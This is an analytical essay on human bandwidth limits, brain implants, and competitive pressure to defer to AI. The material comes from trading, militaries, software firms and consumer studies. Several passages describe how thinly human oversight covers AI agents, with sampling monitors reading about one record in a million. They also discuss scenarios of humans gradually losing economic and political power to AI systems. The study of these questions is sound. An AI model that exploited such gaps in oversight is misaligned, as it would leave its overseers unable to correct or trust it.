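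In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could do as well with a telephone. In their view, people could do any of about a thousand things in the next second and mistake this for being able to do them all at once, so their inner life feels too rich to put into speech. They call this the "Musk illusion". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

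### What the estimate leaves out

*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, almost four times the headline figure, but only about 13 for the words. Once a listener has recognised a word, its remaining sounds add little information. The lower figure is more relevant to someone instructing an AI system, because the system has to identify the words she chose. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a still lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the capacity of cognitive control, the process that coordinates deliberate thought.

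Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he points out that the body can express much more. Describing the posture of 14 major joint groups ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each, takes about 465 bits per second. Another Paradromics article, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, treats this as evidence that a brain limited to 10 bits per second couldn't manage ordinary movement.

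Counting every joint angle in a walk as information misreads the estimate. A person who decides to cross the room doesn't choose the angle of each knee ten times a second, and successive positions of a knee are easy to predict anyway. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raises a more careful objection. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that he finds the evidence on conscious tasks "airtight", but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. This could matter for a surgeon, who relies on manual skill she can't put into words. It matters less for an investor, because physical skills such as balance don't contribute to her work with an AI system.

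Angle has a better argument for implants that record a lot of data. A police camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the number itself takes only a few bits to send. Similarly, an implant may have to record a lot of noisy brain activity to find out which word a person wants. He also thinks people want to see the Grand Canyon and swing a golf club themselves. Such experiences are a good reason to want an implant, but they won't make anyone's work more competitive.

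A harder objection is that the brain may think faster than behaviour reveals. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible. Chess gives some evidence against such a stream. According to Zheng and Meister, even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though examining many at once would win them games.

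Even if the faster stream exists, a person may not be able to communicate through it. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the mental states software can decode, and what the person confirms as her own. A word may be active in her brain only because she is reading it, or because she has just decided not to say it. If she sorts these words herself, as the architect might sort her fleeting impulses, she can communicate only as fast as she can approve them. Jiang therefore expects better interfaces to bring large early gains, especially for people with paralysis, and diminishing returns after that.

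However, a brain with low throughput can still have a lot of influence. In Zheng and Meister's example, the command "Siri: sip beer" could start a long series of precise robot arm movements, because the robot can already recognize a beer and locate the user's mouth. The value of a choice also has little to do with its size in bits. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends his whole soliloquy on one bit, a choice between two options. A faster connection would have transmitted his answer sooner without helping him decide.

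### Seventy-five words a minute

According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, Neuralink says one participant in its speech trial reached 75 words a minute within a week, using a 125,000-word vocabulary and with 5.8% of words wrong. At five letters per word and one bit per letter, that is about 6 bits per second, before allowing for errors. By the same measure, a good typist reaches 10 bits per second, and someone speaking at presentation pace reaches about 13.

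El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) cautions that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification, while academic groups publish theirs in peer-reviewed papers. A Stanford team reached 62 words a minute in 2023, or about 5 bits per second. An earlier academic implant that decoded imagined handwriting managed 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Speeds have risen quickly and are approaching those of ordinary speech, which is what one would expect if the brain sets the limit, but also if engineers are still improving the connection.

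Neuralink's present system picks up the signals that the brain sends to the tongue and larynx when the user tries to speak, and turns them into sounds and then words, according to an earlier iXBT report. The user still has to form each sentence much as anyone else does, so the system gives little reason to expect, as Musk does, that Neuralink's output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". In 2025 researchers also decoded inner speech in real time, but the accuracy was unstable.

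Software could make output faster than speech by finishing people's sentences or acting on short commands. Neuralink's engineers have already built a way to start an agent that runs on Grok, Musk's AI system, without hands or voice. A person could then start hours of work with a single thought. The merged mind would produce far more bits than her brain did, but most of them would come from the AI.

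### An hour on every job

Delay matters more than bandwidth when a merged mind competes with an AI that has no human part. A manager who reads at 28 to 45 characters a second needs four to six minutes to read a 2,000-word contract before she approves or rejects it. Her answer is one bit, which takes a tenth of a second to send at 10 bits per second, so a faster connection would save her at most a tenth of a second.

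The same problem limits any job that people and AI share. If a person does a fraction *h* of the job at normal speed, and AI then does the rest 1,000 times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/1000).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a job that would take one person 100 hours, and the last column gives the result if the AI is a million times faster instead.

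| Part the person keeps | Time for the job | Speed-up | Speed-up with the faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 66 minutes | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 12 minutes | 500 | 999 |
| None | 6 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Someone who does 1% of the job herself takes 11 times as long as a rival who does none of it. When the AI improves, her own time barely falls, and she takes 10,000 times as long as the rival. The two architects with implants were only 10% apart because they spent a fixed amount of time with their AI systems each day, however many jobs the systems finished. A person who instead spends an hour on every job falls further behind each time the AI improves.

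Suppose she spends 40 minutes of her hour reading, 5 typing and 15 thinking. An interface that removed the typing would cut the job from 66 minutes to 61. The job would fall to 21 minutes, compared with her rival's 6, only if the interface also let her understand 40 minutes' worth of text instantly. If Zheng and Meister are right, that would mean changing her brain rather than its connection.

She can let the AI start other jobs while she reads, so it is never idle. But she can't finish more than eight jobs in an eight-hour day, while a rival with the same AI system finishes 80.

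### When the code tripled

A software company ran into this limit after June 2025, when its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 by counting their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally check before they are accepted. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI, and each active developer produced 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

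By the formula, we would expect a doubling if AI did half the work instantly and the other half still went at human speed. This reading is rough, because the changes also got larger and He and colleagues attribute a smaller gain, of about 1.5 times, to AI itself. Consistent with this reading, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

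Reviewers then had to check the extra code. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment doubled. In total, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The fall from 39% to 21% therefore doesn't show that people stopped reviewing carefully, because it happened as the total number of pull requests grew faster than the number with comments.

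Developers may have read the changes they approved without comment, and they approved about half of all pull requests this way even before the mandate. But reviewers with twice the load probably gave each change less attention. Among the changes that reviewers did comment on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more of its code bypass these reviewers.

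The company saw no obvious harm from the missing reviews. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy each change's author was. Either the missing reviews would not have caught much, or the damage takes longer to appear. The researchers couldn't measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. But a manager there who looked only at these figures would have no reason to slow down for human reviewers.

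Academic publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI eventually to both write and review papers. This is one computer scientist's forecast, but it rests on what the software company also found, that people can't read as fast as AI can write.

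### How few decisions are enough?

A person can avoid becoming the bottleneck by deciding a few important things and leaving the rest to the AI, like the investor who decides each morning how much risk to take. The AI then never waits for her, and the formula no longer applies. He and colleagues similarly recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and that they keep track of the code nobody reads.

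The danger is that she stops knowing what she is deciding about. Suppose her AI part completes 10,000 tasks a day and writes a 500-word record of each. In an hour she can read about 50 of them, or 0.5%. If she picks them at random, and can recognise a mistake when she sees one, her chance of finding at least one depends on how common mistakes are:

| Tasks that go wrong | Chance that she finds one |
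|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

These chances would hardly change if the AI did ten million tasks a day. So a person who chooses the sample herself can stay well informed about common problems, however small her share of the work becomes. She can't rely on sampling to catch rare disasters, which may matter most. And if the AI picks or summarises the records, she learns only what it has selected. She is then close to the position of the Nevada referee, with a recommendation and little to check it against.

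Her decisions also go out of date. An AI system that works 1,000 times faster than people does three months' work in a little over two hours. To oversee it as closely as a board that meets every quarter, she would have to check it about eleven times a day, including at night. If she makes decisions only once each morning, that is more like a board meeting every three years. And if she thinks about a difficult question for an hour, the system does about six weeks' work on instructions that she may then change.

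The number of decisions a person must make to stay in control therefore depends on what she is controlling. One decision a year may be enough if it concerns something stable, such as which causes her fortune should support, and she can reverse it if she was wrong. A thousand a day may be too few to control a trading system during a panic.

Many jobs also involve waiting that no AI can shorten, such as for concrete to set or for patients to respond to a drug, which takes weeks. If a fifth of the 100-hour job is such waiting, the rival who keeps no human part is only 5% faster than the person who keeps 1%, instead of 11 times faster. If that person does her thinking during the wait, she loses no time. Waiting protects a builder or a doctor much better than a programmer, and it helps the builder or doctor more than an implant would.

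But people built much of that slow world to suit themselves, and they can rebuild it. Zheng and Meister point out that roads and junctions are designed for drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they expect engineers to redesign the roads for faster machines. People would then do well to keep off them, because they would be too slow to use them safely.

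## How strongly markets, militaries and status select

The strength of competitive pressure on the brain depends on who picks the winners, how soon the losers are gone, and how long someone can last while doing worse than the best. Stock markets have already been rebuilt for faster machines, and people who try to trade at the machines' speed lose money. In other fields, a person can stay slow for years before anyone notices.

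### Trades in 740 nanoseconds

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes too quick for people to take part in. They counted an event when a price ticked at least ten times in a row in one direction and moved by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, more than ten per trading day, some of which lasted 25 milliseconds.

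Most people need about a second to notice a change and act on it, and a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. A trading chip then coming onto the market could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, or nearly 880,000 trades in those 650 milliseconds. One company was building a transatlantic cable to save 5 milliseconds.

The pattern of the price jumps changed at about the limit of human reactions. Jumps that lasted more than a second followed the same statistical law as ordinary price movements, but the law no longer fitted once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues conclude that machines alone set prices on these timescales. They infer this from timing because they had no records of who made the trades, and they invite other explanations.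 *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) gives rough dates for the wider change, from a mixture of human and machine trading in 2007 and 2008 to "almost pure machine trading" in its samples from 2014 and 2021.

When traders race for the same bargain, the first order to arrive gets the price. A trader who spots it half a second later gets nothing, however good her reasons, so she has no room for delay.

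Even when trading machines all behave alike, a person is too slow to gain an advantage from it. In Johnson and colleagues' model, traders look at the last *m* price movements and choose among 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small and many of them follow the same rule. With 10,000 traders and *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the typical price swing is at least 14 times as large as it would be if strategies far outnumbered traders. Adding traders who bet against the popular strategies should shrink the extreme swings about tenfold, but these traders would also have to act within milliseconds, so they would have to be machines.

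People still design trading programs, set limits on their losses and decide when to switch them off. They also make investments that take years to pay off. If a fund expects a share to double in ten years, it loses less than 0.001% of the share's price in expected growth when its managers think for another hour before letting a program place the order. Machines have therefore fully displaced people in trading only where decisions have to be quick. To take over the slow decisions, an AI system would have to be right more often than people are.

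### A quarter of the work in six months

Most firms don't lose a customer by being half a second late, and the pressure to defer to AI often reaches their staff as an instruction from management. At one software company, the chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output without waiting for customers to leave. A manager can select for deferral within a quarter, and can do it by mistake if she measures the amount of code or the number of reports instead of their value.

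Businesses already use AI mostly to complete whole tasks. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Anthropic's model Claude were automated, a higher proportion than among consumers. The figure covers only tasks that people had already chosen to send to Claude, so it doesn't measure how much of the firms' work AI does.

Anthropic has also measured the work of its own researchers. It published the results in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successors. The company rated its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results for August:

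| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person | None |
| AL4 | "Leads": does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | About 65% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%. The rise over six months could mean that Claude is rapidly displacing people, or that it is doing additional work. If people still did the same 100 units of work and Claude led another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share would be 35 out of 135, or 26%. The index doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it measures who did the work rather than who added the value.

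Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Anthropic also sells Claude, so a high figure is good advertising, though it is awkward for a company asking the industry to slow down.

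Human oversight is already spread thin. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' records afterwards. It flagged one or two in every 1,000 for further automated review, about 100,000 a week, and passed about 50 a week to people. That works out to 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read at most about one in a million by this route. Engineers also see what their own agents produce, but they are struggling to keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company.

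### Does handing work over make a company faster?

Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

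METR then examined Anthropic from inside. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, in redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* complains more broadly that nearly everything known about automating AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

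If the estimate is roughly right, it supports half of the advantage premise, since a laboratory that refused to use AI would now fall behind within a year or so. But the gain comes from people and AI working together, and nothing here shows that a laboratory would gain by removing its last researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The redactions also ease some of the pressure on slower rivals, since they can't copy a method that is hidden from them.

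This fits the prediction in *Who's in Charge?* that people will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. The paper's evidence comes from private life, where people aren't competing with rival laboratories. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that they could lead people to believe false things, adopt judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in some of the milder-looking patterns, people asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and tell them when to send them, then came back for the next instruction as soon as they had a reply.

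People gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind than to others. Developers commonly train AI systems on such ratings, so users may be selecting for systems that take over more. These conversations became more common in feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the people who leave feedback may have changed. Even without any competitor, a person could defer more each year if she slightly preferred being told what to do over working it out, and used a product that had learned this preference from millions of others.

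### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

War is the harshest test of an army, but most armies go for years without fighting one. In the meantime, ministers and procurement officers decide what to buy, and they also have budgets to balance and local factories to protect. An army can therefore stay badly organised for decades before its leaders discover the problem within a week of fighting.

In combat, the slack can shrink to seconds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study with the German armed forces' planning office, calls people central to war but also its "weakest link". They get tired and frightened, and can't absorb the data that modern sensors collect. The study, which is not official policy in either country, predicts missiles that fly near the Earth at a mile a second. A ship's crew that detects one 20 miles away would have 20 seconds to respond, and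 an officer who took ten seconds to decide whether to fire would use up half that time.

A person can instead decide in advance. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, and the crew chooses when to turn that mode on. The crew's choice is like the investor's decision in the morning, but more dangerous. Deciding in advance keeps a person in charge as long as she can foresee when the automatic mode will be safe, which is easier on an empty ocean than near an airport.

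The study's best case for human judgement is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 overrode an automated warning system that wrongly reported an American missile attack. His success is less surprising because real nuclear attacks are so rare that an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right. But Petrov also had a reason for doubt that the system lacked. The system had reported only a handful of missiles, and he thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch far more.

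A faster officer, or one with a better screen, might have done no better. Petrov needed a few minutes and permission to doubt the machine. If both sides had built forces that had to launch within seconds, neither could have risked giving an officer those minutes. A race for speed could therefore remove human judgement even while everyone agreed that such judgement was useful.

### Why jammed drones need less of a pilot

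Drones in the war in Ukraine have become more autonomous because both armies jam the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. A drone that loses the link usually misses, so engineers have added software that steers it through the last stretch to a target the pilot has already picked. This change has little to do with the slowness of human brains.

Armies can sometimes counter jamming without giving drones more autonomy. By 2025 both armies were also flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until the end, though the spool adds weight and the fibre can break. As long as this works, it removes the pressure that jamming puts on the human part. The pressure returns if one pilot has to control many drones, because a pilot with 50 drones in the air for ten minutes has an average of 12 seconds for each.

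Commanders have their own reasons to hold back from using autonomous weapons. Suppose jamming stops 80 of 100 piloted drones and the other 20 hit their targets. The same number of autonomous drones might hit 60 targets, but also five of the army's own vehicles. That is three times as many targets destroyed, but the officer whose soldiers were in those vehicles may never use the drones again, and a court may ask why she used them at all. Commanders also need to predict what a weapon will do before they can plan around it. An enemy can exploit a machine that always mistakes the same cheap decoy for a tank.

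The weight of these reasons depends on how the war is going. A winning army can wait for more reliable software, but one about to lose a city may accept the five vehicles, and its opponent may then feel obliged to do the same.

### Better-rested soldiers

The UK Ministry of Defence and its German partners propose improving the human part instead of removing it. They describe human augmentation as "the binding agent between people and machines", and expect whoever combines the two best to win future wars. They think brain interfaces linked to machine learning could make decisions faster and better. But they consider such interfaces immature, and their most practical advice is about sleep, food and water, where armies could make large gains at low cost.

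Four years later, Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025) judged military augmentation "still some way off". Its examples are physical, such as exoskeletons, the powered or sprung frames that help soldiers carry loads. These had shown some benefits in tests, but the evidence that the benefits would matter in the field was not yet convincing, and the powered frames need a lot of energy.

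The case for trying anyway is based on competition with rivals. Strategic Command (2021), the British command that includes the study's authors, argued on its blog that countries able to use augmentation would have an advantage over those that "cannot or will not". The study goes further, arguing that ethicists and public opinion should be heard but should not decide the matter, since a country that refuses augmentation may surrender its security to others that don't. This is indirect coercion between states, which soldiers would experience as an order.

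Augmentation and autonomy also help with different problems. A planner who has slept well will probably write a better plan for next month, but she still couldn't judge 50 incoming missiles in 20 seconds. Armies may therefore pay to improve the people who plan campaigns while removing people entirely from the fastest decisions.

### Credit for thinking

Status depends on colleagues, neighbours and strangers online, who each decide for themselves whom to admire. They may admire a result or the person's effort in getting it. A mathematician who leaves a proof to an AI system gets it sooner. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true will be grateful, but those who would have admired her for finding the proof have less reason to if they know the AI system found it.

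Readers often can't tell whether an author thought an essay through or an AI system wrote it. Suppose they would give ten points of credit in the first case and none in the second. If AI wrote 70% of the essays, each one gets three points on average. An author who values the effort of thinking at four points then does better to let AI write for her, even though readers would give her ten if they could be sure she had done the thinking. Each author who gives up lowers the credit for the rest. In this example, thinking an essay through stops being worth the effort once AI writes more than 60% of the essays, and prestige then goes to whoever publishes most.

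Live performance avoids this problem. A chess audience can watch the player think, and an examiner can ask a student to defend her thesis aloud. People in these settings gain prestige through visible effort, so they have to use their own brains unless they can hide an AI system in an earpiece or an implant. Better brain–computer interfaces would make such a system easier to hide.

People also care about authorship when nobody else knows who wrote something. *Who's in Charge?* reports that some people who sent messages Claude had written for them later regretted it, even though the recipients may never have found out. One phrase the researchers picked out was "it wasn't me".

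Losing status is slower and gentler than losing a trade. A writer whom the public ignores can keep her job and the respect of twenty friends who like the way she thinks. There are many such circles, and each can decide what it admires. Status therefore selects less strongly than markets or militaries, at least for people who don't need a large audience to earn a living.

### How long a slow firm can last

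Economists regularly find that good factories get about twice as much from the same labour and materials as bad ones in the same narrow industry. Gaps this large can persist because competition doesn't quickly remove every bad factory. Customers stay with worse producers out of habit or because the alternative is far away, and some owners would rather earn less than change how they work.

The size of the disadvantage makes a great difference to how long this can last. Suppose a firm of accountants who do their own thinking takes in $1 million a year, spends $900,000 and has $2 million in savings. Rivals who defer to AI then force prices down:

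| Fall in prices | The firm's yearly result | How long its savings last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 profit | It doesn't need them |
| 15% | $50,000 loss | 40 years |
| 50% | $400,000 loss | 5 years |

Stubborn accountants can keep working for their whole careers if their competitors have only a small advantage, which weakens the claim that competition will soon eliminate every hobbyist. But the 50% row is the relevant one if AI systems become much cheaper than people, and few firms start with savings of two years' income.

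Slack also tends to run out at particular moments. The accountants may be happy to earn less than they could, but when they retire, the highest bidder for the firm is likely to be someone who plans to run it with AI. A bank deciding whether to renew their loan may also be less willing than they are to accept lower earnings so that they can keep doing arithmetic themselves. A way of working can therefore last thirty years without losing to a competitor, then end abruptly when the firm is sold or its loan comes due.

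### Living on capital

Owners can avoid competitive pressure more easily than stubborn accountants, because they don't need to work. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI would even protect their relative position. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, everyone could use about equally good AI advisers, so existing fortunes would all grow at the same rate. A slow thinker with a million dollars would stay half as rich as a quick thinker with two million, if both reinvested the same proportion. This would remove the gap between 5% and 10% growth that reduced those who kept control to 1% of the economy.

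The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owners can keep their position so easily. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and they had the kind of money that railways and factories needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, in many countries without any violence.

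Part of the reason was that the best investments were new. Landowners understood farms, but the industrialist knew far better than they did what a factory could earn on a given site, so they couldn't charge him enough rent to capture his profits. He could then use those profits to build a second factory without their money. Buying a little of everything wouldn't have saved them, because nobody can buy shares in a firm that doesn't exist yet or doesn't need investors. Today's index funds also leave out most start-ups.

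Millidge argues that even if only 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share must shrink geometrically. That is correct, but how fast it shrinks matters. Suppose the economy doubles each round, newcomers take a fixed fraction of the new wealth, and existing holders divide the rest in proportion to what they own.

| Newcomers' part of new wealth | Original owners' share after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
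|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

A 1% leak is almost harmless, because the economy would have to double 138 times, growing about 10<sup>41</sup> times, before the original owners' share halved. Millidge's conclusion depends on his further guess that incumbents capture less than half of new value, both in industrial history and today. With a leak of that size, they lose nearly all of their share of the economy, although after ten doublings they are still about 58 times richer than at the start. He expects most people to live better than they do now while this happens, for decades or even centuries.

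The newcomers in his scenario are AI systems that trade and save for themselves, though he admits that companies have little direct reason to build them because obedient systems are more useful. If the newcomers were instead people or merged minds, wealth would change hands without leaving humanity. This change would still favour deferring to AI components if the new fortunes went to whoever first let theirs act on an opportunity nobody yet understood.

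Owners may lose control of their companies before they lose their shares. Millidge notes that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and care more about it than someone with small stakes in 500 firms. AI managers would widen that gap. An owner who lives on dividends from companies she can't follow has plenty of time to think, but her thinking may affect little beyond her own household.

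All this assumes that governments keep enforcing her property rights. *Dos Capital*, a reply to an essay about inequality after full automation, questions the assumption that humans will keep most of the capital, or any control of the future, once AI systems can do everything humans do. One reason to worry is that states may no longer need their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and welfare states to pass some of the wealth on to people who no longer work.

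His own precedent suggests the delay could be long but not permanent. Britain's House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, could still veto laws in 1909, many decades after industry had overtaken farming. That year it rejected a budget that would have taxed land, and in 1911 it lost the veto.

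## Whether demand protects real human judgement

Few people own enough to live on dividends. A slow thinker who has to work needs buyers who will spend more money, or accept lower quality, to have something done or decided by a person. This human premium looks large when researchers ask people what they prefer. It is smaller when people rate identical work labelled as human or AI, and it often disappears when they have to spend their own money.

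### One story under two names

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the readers learned that GPT-4 had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had. The readers then rated the story and said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending.

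The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a rating from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. But readers offered about 18 cents for the ending under either label, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and spent about the same time reading. Afterwards, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who had seen the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower but offered no less for the ending.

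These readers were already halfway through and may have wanted to know what happened. Someone choosing a book in a shop might never start one by an AI. Still, the result is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one in *Struggle Premium* (2026), where 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. People can say this in a survey without spending any money.

The effect of labels on ratings is better established. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) found that people rated artworks lower when they were labelled as AI-made, and that the size of the drop in ratings of profundity and worth depended on people's attitude to AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) collected 2,780 responses from readers comparing literary passages. Readers chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when it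 was labelled as human-written.

Thirteen AI models also favoured passages labelled as human-written, even when the alternative was credited to "an award-winning AI". Artificial customers might therefore keep human tastes for a while, perhaps because they learned from human writing. But this preference is for the label, and a developer could probably train it away.

### Games with and without a person

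*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the closest test of whether buyers would pay for the human part of a merged mind. In the study, 296 people and another 180 who worked in creative industries designed computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, starting from plain versions of games like Pong. They could test their games and had three rounds to improve them. They were compared with an AI model that sent a single idea to the same coding agent and could not test the result. Buyers, including 549 people who had not designed games, said how much they would pay to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

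In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. The professionals' games did better than the amateurs' but fell 0.16 standard deviations short of the AI's. Replacing the person's ideas with the AI's made the games more valuable, so the biological share, measured by value, was negative.

The AI kept most of its lead over human designers when buyers knew who had designed each game. Across the studies, its lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. The difference could easily be chance, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about six cents, so buyers may place a small premium on human design. Some buyers also learned that their money would go to the human designer, and this made no detectable difference.

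This evidence concerns only a minute's play and a few cents, and the buyers didn't know the designers. The label also said that the person had worked with an AI, so nobody could buy a game made without one, though that is the right comparison for merged minds. Before they read the AI's idea, the designers had expected to win, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17. A person in a merged mind could also sincerely but wrongly believe that customers pay for her judgement.

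### When there is only one copy

Buyers seem to value human work more when they want something unique. In six studies, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that people favoured human labour more strongly for products that express their beliefs or personality, and traced this to a wish for uniqueness (*Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, 2020).

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44%, but that of AI-made art by only 21%. A game that anyone can download lacks this exclusivity.

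Imas suggests that people feel AI could always make another copy. Buyers may feel the same about a merged artist's work if they learn that she followed her AI system's sketch. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued AI-labelled art less even when the AI had only helped a person. Nautilus reports that the research consisted of six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. Participants valued joint work less than human work but more than work by AI alone, according to Columbia Business School. An artist who admits to using AI therefore risks losing some of the premium for human work, which she could keep by hiding it.

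### Decisions about right and wrong

People may care more about who decides when the decision could send someone to prison. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. Participants didn't want machines to make morally important decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. Participants objected even when the decision turned out well.

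That evidence concerns what people find acceptable, and it doesn't show how much they would give up to get a human decision. The studies also predate capable chatbots. If the aversion comes from a belief that machines don't feel, it may weaken as machines seem more sympathetic. Flint's residents did give up accuracy to get human decisions about their pipes, but they may not have known how much.

Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to make machines more acceptable, including limiting them to advice. Some showed promise, although the aversion was hard to eliminate. But limiting a machine to advice can keep a person in the job without making her think, as with the Nevada referee.

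### Donors who weren't told

A charity that hires fundraisers wants donations, whatever the donors feel about machines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants each had a typed conversation and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

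Nobody told the donors whether they were talking to a person, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen the AI. It does show a weakness in the demand argument, because the canvasser's customer is the charity, which gains from satisfying donors' preference for people only if donors can tell the difference and give less to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

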